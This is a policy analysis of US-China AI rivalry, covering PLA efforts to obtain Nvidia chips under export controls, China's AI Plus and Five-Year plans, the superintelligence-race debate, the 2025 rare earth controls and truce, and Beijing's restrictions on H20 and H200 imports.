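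The way each group chose its articles probably explains much of the difference. Most of Bresnick's search terms paired AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which favoured authors who study escalation. Wang and colleagues read journals in which many authors work on narrower problems, such as correcting sonar data or predicting when equipment will fail. Their sample is also more recent, so interest in escalation may have declined, but two samples chosen so differently cannot establish a trend. More likely, China's strategists worry about escalation while many of the engineers building the systems write about other things.

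The Chinese military analysts Bresnick cites worry openly about escalation and repeatedly call military AI a "double-edged sword", but they appear to favour developing it because they see it as the PLA's best chance of winning.

### Whether the chip controls hinder the PLA

Procurement records show more about chips than the journals do. The PLA was already buying AI widely in 2020, two years before the broad US chip export controls. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from that year.

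Later records show that the PLA kept looking for American chips. The business data company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and over 540 of them named specific AI chips. Nearly half of the requests for named models were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, citing the New York Times, reports that units working on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks were among those looking for Nvidia chips.

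The title of WireScreen's own announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), says that the PLA obtained the chips, but a request proves only that a unit wanted one. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, has better evidence of purchases. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or around $30,000 each. Fifty-six chips would be far too few to train a leading model. According to C4ADS, the buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and to obscure military and intelligence ties.

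The PLA may not need to train its own AI model. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The DeepSeek model had 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and 16 could run eight copies. Controls that make it hard to assemble tens of thousands of chips may therefore do little to stop a military laboratory from using a model that someone else has trained.

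McFaul and Bresnick nonetheless argue that the controls help the United States. They found PLA requests for systems built on DeepSeek for translation, drone control, cyberattack training and propaganda. Since private companies make China's best models, they reason, anything that slows those companies will eventually slow the PLA. This is plausible, particularly as DeepSeek's founder has called the chip embargo his company's main problem. But the argument assumes that the PLA needs the very best models, and the requests do not show that a somewhat older model would fail at these tasks. McFaul and Bresnick also acknowledge that they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses. They published their case in April 2026, just before a congressional committee discussed tighter restrictions.

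Many of the requests in the documents also require domestic technology, a sign of self-reliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA would not rely on American chips because of the security risk. Nvidia has an interest in that argument, and the requests for its chips partly contradict it. Together, the requests suggest that the PLA prefers Chinese suppliers but still wants Nvidia hardware for some projects.

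All this evidence comes from what the PLA chose to publish, and foreign researchers cannot always recheck it. Probasco and colleagues translated the requests with a language model and checked the original Chinese in their analysis, but they cite no individual documents because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a translation of a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence, likewise reports that the link to the complete issue had stopped working. The public requests exclude classified projects and are mostly small, often with deadlines of three to six months. They also do not show whether suppliers delivered anything that worked.

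PLA writings do not show that the chip controls have held back the Chinese military. Most of the articles Bresnick reviewed predate the controls. In the later literature, Wang and colleagues found three problems most prominent: poor data and algorithms, officers who do not understand AI, and vulnerabilities that AI creates. More Nvidia chips would help with some of the computing work but would not give the PLA combat data or better-trained officers. Projects that units cancelled or delayed for lack of chips would be stronger evidence of harm, but the PLA has good reason to keep those secret.

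## The AI Plus plan and whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence

The PLA builds on models from private companies, so the pace of Chinese military AI depends partly on civilian policy. AI Plus, the government's main programme for civilian AI, is a good case for asking whether American policy led China to accelerate. The State Council published detailed instructions for the programme on 26 August 2025, 34 days after the White House published its AI Action Plan.

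### What the State Council asked for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, when AI should also be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, China is meant to have become a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

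Journalists often make the 2030 target sound bigger than it is. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) and VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) both describe it as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. The State Council's target covers only devices and agents, and it doesn't define who has to adopt them. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and watches, so people replacing their old phones could meet much of the target. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* notes that nobody can measure the goals objectively, but expects local officials to design programmes around them.

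Most of the plan's policy tools are familiar from earlier Chinese industrial policy. The State Council promises public money, government procurement and long-term state investment, but doesn't say how much. It wants a national computing network, better AI chips and the technology for very large computing clusters. Universities are to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. Ministries have since added plans for individual industries. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark companies.

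The State Council's AI Plus plan mentions neither the United States nor artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to ChinaTalk, it refers to national security once, in a passage on domestic governance, while the White House's plan uses the phrase 24 times. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the Chinese document, said the drafters agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk. An NDRC official told reporters that the measures responded to problems raised by businesses (GMT8 Press' *Opinions on Further Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence +" Action* (2025)).

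The American AI Action Plan cannot have caused AI Plus. The dates are better evidence of this than the fact that AI Plus doesn't mention the United States, which proves little. The Chinese government first announced AI Plus in March 2024, and the State Council approved the detailed version on 31 July 2025, eight days after the American plan came out. Officials could hardly have written a document on six fields, with contributions from across the bureaucracy, in that time. The American chip controls of October 2022, however, came early enough to have influenced AI Plus.

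### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan also has a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, and another mostly on AI Plus.

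Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for MERICS just before the plan's adoption, describes an "all-in embrace" of AI that might not succeed. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the same government "remarkably subdued", although Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 top-ranked language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed a new confidence. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

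Each of them could find support in the text, because the planners were much firmer about some goals than others. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, they promise "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies, but not for AI models. They want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". They promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and encourage "actively exploring pathways" for general AI.

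Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Politburo had already told officials to take AGI seriously in April 2023, but only in a meeting summary. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina contributor, argues that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and does not carry the American emphasis on human-like intelligence. That distinction looks doubtful because Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated the term as "artificial general intelligence". Her better evidence is that the government's 2026 work report left AGI out. Officials seem to regard AGI as a subject for long-term research that need not affect this year's work.

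Some of the caution about clusters has domestic causes. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had built data centres without enough regard for electricity supply or demand. Planners now want "orderly" construction and want companies to share chips through public cloud services. Schaefer attributes this drive for efficiency to the American chip controls, one of the more specific claims about how the controls have affected the plan.

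### The dispute over superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the theory behind a race to build it. Once AI can do AI research, it can help build a better successor, which does the research faster. The first country with such AI keeps pulling ahead until it can make weapons no rival can counter. A government that believed this would probably concentrate its best chips and researchers in a few laboratories and worry much less about how many factories used AI.

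Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want AI to "turbocharge" many sectors. He relied mainly on the 2017 AI plan and AI Plus. On the Brookings podcast in June, he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they believe in AI without sharing the American faith in AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly reads the Five-Year Plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

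*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Technology companies, which gain from light regulation, did much of the lobbying. Rendall and his co-authors say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public", and they fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one.

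Americans who believe in a race have support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Chinese companies are better sources on Chinese intentions than an American recommendation. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among those explicitly aiming for superintelligence. The report they cite says only that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the main objective, although Wu did call superintelligence the ultimate goal in September 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI.

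By late 2026 some Chinese companies were talking about AI that improves itself, which is the first step in the race theory. The AI blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This is compatible with most of what Chan says, because Chan mainly describes policymakers.

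Official language has changed too. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal evidently takes the possibility seriously, but a warning about the danger is poor evidence that the leadership wants to reach superintelligence first.

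Two months earlier, the Foreign Ministry had said that it "attaches importance" to Donald Trump's use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. The ministry was probably being polite, since the two presidents had just met. The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao is more critical in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), arguing that a new label does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity much outside the technology sector, especially in America.

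Chan's side is more convincing about government policy up to the spring of 2026. Every major plan gives far more space to using AI than to AGI, and the government has acted in line with those plans. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that after Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would be reluctant to delay its own laboratories. By November, however, it was harder to defend the claim that Chinese officials pay no attention to superintelligence.

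R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that American politicians often use the idea of a race to justify policies after the fact, whereas the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China". Chorzempa also finds the two governments' plans more alike than their reputations suggest. The Chinese planners write of "fierce international competition" and repeatedly call for faster AI development. They may well believe they are in a race, but one that a country wins through industry and exports as well as by building the best model.

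### What the investment figures can show

The American lead in AI spending looks overwhelming in Chan's figures. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

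These figures leave out Chinese state money, which is hard to add up. Chan mentions a national venture capital fund of $138 billion, with robotics among its main targets. But officials gave the fund a 20-year life when they announced it in March 2025, and expected local governments and private investors to provide much of the money. Even if the fund spent everything on AI in one year, that would be about a fifth of what the four American companies planned for 2026.

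Bank lending may matter more. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that loans to small and medium technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $520 billion) by the end of 2025, and that some large banks wanted to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. These loans cover every kind of technology, and borrowers have to repay them. Subsidies also make Chinese budgets go further, which investment totals don't show. Charles Sun of Yale cites reports that subsidies cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI chips.

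State money narrows the gap but, on these figures, does not appear to close it. Chinese companies cannot buy chips that Washington refuses to license, so low spending does not show that China has chosen not to race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's focus on other goals both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. If the constraints matter more, American policy explains part of China's apparent preference for practical AI.

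### DeepSeek and the timing of Chinese decisions

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and coding, and anyone could download and modify it for free. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. In February, Xi met Liang and other private business leaders in Beijing.

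The state had not planned this success. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before that month. In ChinaTalk's interpretation, Beijing concluded from DeepSeek's success that open-source development was China's main advantage in AI. The State Council then gave open source its own section in the AI Plus instructions. The 2021 Five-Year Plan had already supported open-source communities, so DeepSeek raised the priority of an existing policy. Companies had their own reasons to publish models. Graylin says Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

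Alibaba's investment plan shows how hard it is to separate DeepSeek's influence from Washington's. The company announced the plan on 24 February 2025, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and six weeks after the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Either event could have influenced the decision, as could growing demand for cloud computing. The venture capital fund followed in March, and its timing is just as ambiguous.

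The Five-Year Plan has the same problem on a larger scale. Triolo finds it sharper and more concerned with security than the 2021 plan, and notes that officials wrote the earlier plan before the broad chip controls. They also wrote it before ChatGPT, so Beijing would have given AI more space in 2026 even without American restrictions. The controls better explain the new plan's language about chips.

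### Deployment and frontier work

China's push to deploy AI has strong domestic causes. China's planners complain of weak demand, pressure on jobs and a changing population, and VandeHei adds that the population has shrunk for four years in a row. The State Council wants AI agents to do jobs that employers struggle to fill, and China would have needed that help whatever Washington did.

American policy may have indirectly helped deployment. Chinese companies short of chips worked harder on efficient models, which are cheaper for customers to run. Chan says efficiency matters much more to Chinese companies than to American ones, largely out of necessity. But the shortage also leaves Chinese companies with less computing power to serve customers, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

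The controls probably slowed China's frontier AI development more than they spurred it, at least up to 2026. Liang's complaint about the chip embargo supports this view. Chinese companies stayed within months of the American leaders partly through better engineering but also, according to Chan, by using smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on other models' outputs, a technique called distillation. Necessity may have improved the engineering, but that doesn't mean China would have advanced more slowly with all the chips it wanted.

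On this evidence, China probably deployed AI faster mainly for its own reasons, and American policy influenced how Chinese companies built models more than how soon they built them. The state could still make frontier work a higher priority. The clearest sign would be a decision to build the very large clusters that planners were only studying in March 2026 and to reserve them for a few leading laboratories.

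## The October 2025 rare earth controls as counter-pressure

Chinese companies could work around the American chip controls but could not make Washington lift them. The Chinese government had more leverage because it could restrict exports of rare earths, 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. In October 2025 it threatened to do so worldwide, and three weeks later Washington agreed to suspend one of its own export rules.

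### From Madrid to the tariff threat

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in retaliation for Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. The two governments agreed on a tariff truce in May and later extended it to 10 November, according to China Daily. In September, their negotiators met in Madrid for a fourth round of talks.

On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies, so two listed owners with 25% each are enough. BIS presented this as a way to stop listed companies from diverting goods. MOFCOM said the rule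 affected thousands of Chinese companies. It also complained about other measures the United States took in the 20 days after Madrid, including new sanctions listings and a decision to go ahead with port fees on Chinese ships.

MOFCOM announced its own controls on 9 October in six notices. The notices added five rare earths to the seven already under licence, and also covered processing equipment, lithium batteries and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. Notice 61 went furthest because it applied to goods made in foreign factories.

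The next day Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on all critical software. MOFCOM replied that China did not want a tariff war but was not afraid of one (Moritsugu, Associated Press, 2025). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that nobody in Beijing had picked up the phone. MOFCOM then disclosed that working-level officials had met on 13 October, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*.

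### Why chipmakers need rare earths

A little dysprosium or terbium helps a neodymium magnet keep its strength when it gets hot. Chipmaking machines use strong magnets in the motors that position silicon wafers, and data centres use magnets in hard drives and cooling fans. Notice 61 covers neodymium magnets only if they contain dysprosium or terbium, so it excludes many ordinary ones. Chip factories also use sputtering targets, pieces of metal that a machine bombards with ions to knock atoms loose, which then settle on the wafer as a thin film. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of the machines that etch circuits with plasma.

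China makes about 90% of the world's permanent magnets, according to S&P Global's *Rare earth restrictions reignite US-China trade war* (2025). Replacing that supply would take years. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan spent more than a decade looking for other suppliers and still bought roughly 60% of its rare earths from China. By the spring of 2026 the State Department had signed 27 minerals agreements, as E&E News' *Trump admin touts 27 mineral deals in bid to counter China* reports, but companies still have to build most of the mines and refineries.

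In May 2026, 13 months after the first Chinese controls, the White House was still asking Beijing to address shortages of yttrium and scandium, according to BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). The world uses so little of some of these metals that investors have little reason to build a refinery for them without government support.

### How MOFCOM copied American rules

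Notice 61 was the first Chinese rare earth rule to apply outside China's borders. The law firm Jones Day (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American techniques in the notice.

The first is a content threshold, which MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), in CSET's translation, sets at 0.1% of a listed product's value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Suppose a German company makes a €50,000 motor part with one of the listed magnets. If the part contained €50 worth of Chinese dysprosium, the company would need MOFCOM's permission to ship it to a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines.

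MOFCOM also claimed control over listed goods that foreign factories make from Chinese rare earths with Chinese processing technology, much as Washington controls chips from factories that use American equipment. MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences to listed companies and to subsidiaries in which they held at least 50%, a threshold it copied from the rule BIS had adopted ten days earlier.

In principle, MOFCOM would also refuse licences to military users. It would decide case by case on materials for research on AI with potential military uses, and for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment to produce either. MOFCOM could therefore slow supplies to the factories that make Nvidia's chips without announcing a ban. The logic chip limit is close to the one BIS set in October 2022.

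It was unclear how many products the notice covered. It lists magnets, sputtering targets, and parts that contain the magnets. *China Accuses US of Stoking Panic by Distorting Rare-Earth Controls* reports that a MOFCOM spokeswoman, He Yongqian, denied that every product with a trace of Chinese rare earths would need a licence. But the declaration that suppliers had to pass on to customers described the 0.1% threshold as applying to any product "that can be used independently", so a manufacturer could reasonably have feared that its finished goods would need one.

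### Defence, retaliation or bargaining

MOFCOM justified the controls mainly on non-proliferation grounds, saying that medium and heavy rare earths have important military uses. It said the controls were "not export bans" and that it would approve all compliant applications for civilian use. He Yongqian said in China Today's *China to optimize rare earth export controls, facilitate legitimate trade* (2025) that the controls did not target any particular country. Yet Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a ministry spokesman also presented them as a response to the Affiliates Rule. China Daily later wrote that new American restrictions had prompted "resolute countermeasures".

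The non-proliferation argument is hard to believe as a full explanation, since MOFCOM suspended the controls three weeks later as part of a trade deal. The same doubt applies to Washington's claim that the Affiliates Rule was a security measure, since Washington gave up the rule in the same deal.

Retaliation explains the timing of the controls better than their content. MOFCOM had ten days to respond to the American Affiliates Rule, eight of them a national holiday. That is very little time to write six technical notices, and MOFCOM said it had assessed their effects and informed other governments beforehand. It had probably prepared much of the package earlier and waited for an occasion to use it. The Americans may have done the same, since the docket number on their rule suggests that BIS opened the file in May.

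The controls also fit an idea that Xi set out in April 2020. He told the party's economic commission that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies and retaliate if they did. *Qiushi* published the speech that autumn, two years before the first broad American chip controls. Chinese policy therefore aims to reduce China's dependence on other countries while keeping them dependent on Chinese goods.

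Greer called the controls "a global supply-chain power grab". MOFCOM accused Washington of a "double standard", saying that the American control list had more than 3,000 items to China's roughly 900, and that the share of American content that brings a foreign-made product under US controls can be as low as 0%. The point about the threshold has some force, but the number of items proves little, since a single entry can cover one product or a whole class. Beijing was also now making the kind of claim over foreign-made goods that it had long condemned.

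European companies faced pressure from both the American and Chinese governments. Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025) describes how MOFCOM tried to assure European and American companies that most would get licences. The American rule had already threatened Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the day after BIS issued the rule. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of basic chips. Despite MOFCOM's assurances about licences, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan before the end of October to reduce Europe's dependence on Chinese raw materials.

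### What the two sides suspended

Negotiators settled the main terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to MOFCOM, each side agreed to suspend its recent controls for a year, the United States its Affiliates Rule and China its measures of 9 October. Both sides also suspended their port fees. The United States removed a 10% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and kept another 24% tariff on hold.

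MOFCOM had promised only to suspend the October measures, but the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The White House also said China would issue general licences for these materials and end its investigations of American chip companies, Fortune (2025) reported. MOFCOM's account proved more accurate, as the April controls stayed in force. By May 2026, according to Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win*, the White House was tacitly accepting that the Chinese licensing system would last. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements after that month's summit did not mention the help with shortages that Washington had announced.

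During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two presidents endorsed an extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, but only until January 2027. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the extension beside a new trade board and reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) give the dates for the two main measures. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) covers most of the others.

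| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees and other shipping measures | United States | 9 January 2027 |
| Rare earth and related controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| 24% additional tariff on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on American-linked ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
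| Restrictions on 27 American companies and organisations | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 January 2027 |

The American chip controls, China's April 2025 licensing rules and its ban on dual-use exports to the American military all remain in force. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists Notice 61 as taking effect on 11 January 2027, though another extension would postpone it.

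### What Chinese officials and analysts concluded

MOFCOM said the truce talks had shown that "equality, respect and mutual benefit" could solve problems. It did not credit the rare earth controls for the truce. Crediting them would have undermined its earlier insistence that the controls targeted nobody. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, said the recent disruptions were not what China had wished to see.

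Chinese scholars commented in similar terms when the two sides extended the truce. Song Guoyou of Fudan University told Ma that both were honouring their commitments, and Cheng Dawei of Renmin University called the extension an "anchor of stability" for markets. The experts in the article also urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, although Beijing had gained from doing so a year earlier. Zhou Mi of MOFCOM's research academy came closer to describing the method in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), calling the latest suspension a sign of goodwill and saying that clear signals let companies anticipate changes in supply. Because the suspension expires in two months, companies also know that the controls could return.

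After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, several outside analysts said that Trump had won little from three summits that year while Xi had become stronger on the world stage, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Whether pressure brought Beijing to the table

China had been negotiating with the United States since the spring, so the Affiliates Rule cannot have been what started the talks. After 9 October, the main change was in what Washington was willing to concede. In 2022 China protested the chip controls and filed a WTO complaint, but won no concessions. In 2025 Washington twice eased export rules in deals over rare earths, first on chip design software and then on the Affiliates Rule. The December 2024 ban on gallium and germanium had no comparable result, perhaps because losing those metals would have cost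 the American economy little.

American pressure may still have influenced the terms. Trump's tariff was due on 1 November, and China agreed to suspend its controls just before that date. Trump also wanted a successful summit, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested extending the tariff truce while the threats continued. A single episode cannot show how much each factor mattered.

China's leverage also achieved less than its government might have hoped. The deal largely restored the terms in place before 29 September, with a somewhat lower American tariff, and left the chip controls of 2022 to 2024 unchanged. BIS still issued the remote-access rule about a week after both governments extended the truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls were still in dispute when the presidents met in Shenzhen.

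On 17 November, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the remote-access rule, but a week later it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. It had good reason to hold back, because cutting off supplies would probably have revived the tariff fight, and it would have given American and European governments another reason to pay for their own refineries.

The case supports the view that Beijing gets more from negotiations when it can apply pressure of its own. So far, that pressure has worked against new American measures but not against the chip controls already in place.

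## Beijing's response to changing access to Nvidia chips

Since 2025 Washington has twice relaxed its chip controls to let Nvidia sell a chip to Chinese companies, first the H20 and then the H200. Chinese officials had objected to the controls since 2022, yet they discouraged companies from buying the H20 and let only a small share of the H200s into mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented better Nvidia chips in other countries, until the United States restricted that too in a November 2026 rule.

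### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that BIS set in October 2023. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H200's. Its fast memory partly makes up for this when it runs trained models, because a processor doing this work spends much of its time waiting for data.

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence even for the H20, but it reversed course in July and started granting them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology while it kept the best chips for itself. According to the Financial Times, some Chinese leaders found the remark insulting.

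On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or shut it down remotely. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. The White House had proposed location checks in its AI Action Plan eight days earlier, so the regulator had some reason to ask. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence of any, just as it had published none against Micron in 2023.

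Officials then pressured buyers. Bloomberg reported in August that they had advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing never published a ban.

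A few Chinese customers had licences for Nvidia's H20 chip by late August, but Nvidia had sold them no H20s in the quarter that had just ended, Fortune (2025) reported. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded, according to Fortune. They came to about $50 million, according to the financial data site VectorShift.

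In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress attributed the missing orders to geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. The US government may also have caused some of the delay. It wanted 15% of the proceeds, but by late August it had not published a regulation to collect the money.

### The H200 and the Hong Kong stockpile

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200. It performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was already one behind the company's best.

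The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the offer law on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under its strict conditions, Nvidia could ship China at most half as many of the chips as it shipped to customers in the United States, and had to show that Chinese orders would not take factory capacity from American ones. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers to keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely.

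Each batch also had to pass through an American laboratory. The laboratory could not be under Chinese control, but it could test a sample instead of every chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips had to enter the United States before going to China, and Washington charged a 25% tariff on these imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxed the imports instead.

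By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy Nvidia chips, but Beijing was holding up the orders. Companies needed approval from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, for every purchase. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

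Beijing relaxed its restrictions that summer. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the first deliveries in the quarter to 26 July, and that they brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips on the mainland by mid-August. Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each.

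Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the remaining chips in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the roughly 500,000 that Nvidia was then holding, mostly for Chinese customers, would need about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling.

In August Nvidia forecast $108 billion in revenue for the quarter to 25 October, assuming that China would buy no data-centre processors. But it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China that quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be about 80,000 H200s at roughly $30,000 each, the average price in the purchases that C4ADS traced. Some may have stayed in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China.

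In early November Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). At an assumed price of about $30,000 each, the chips would be worth about $18 billion. That is far more than Nvidia had sold, so Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of them.

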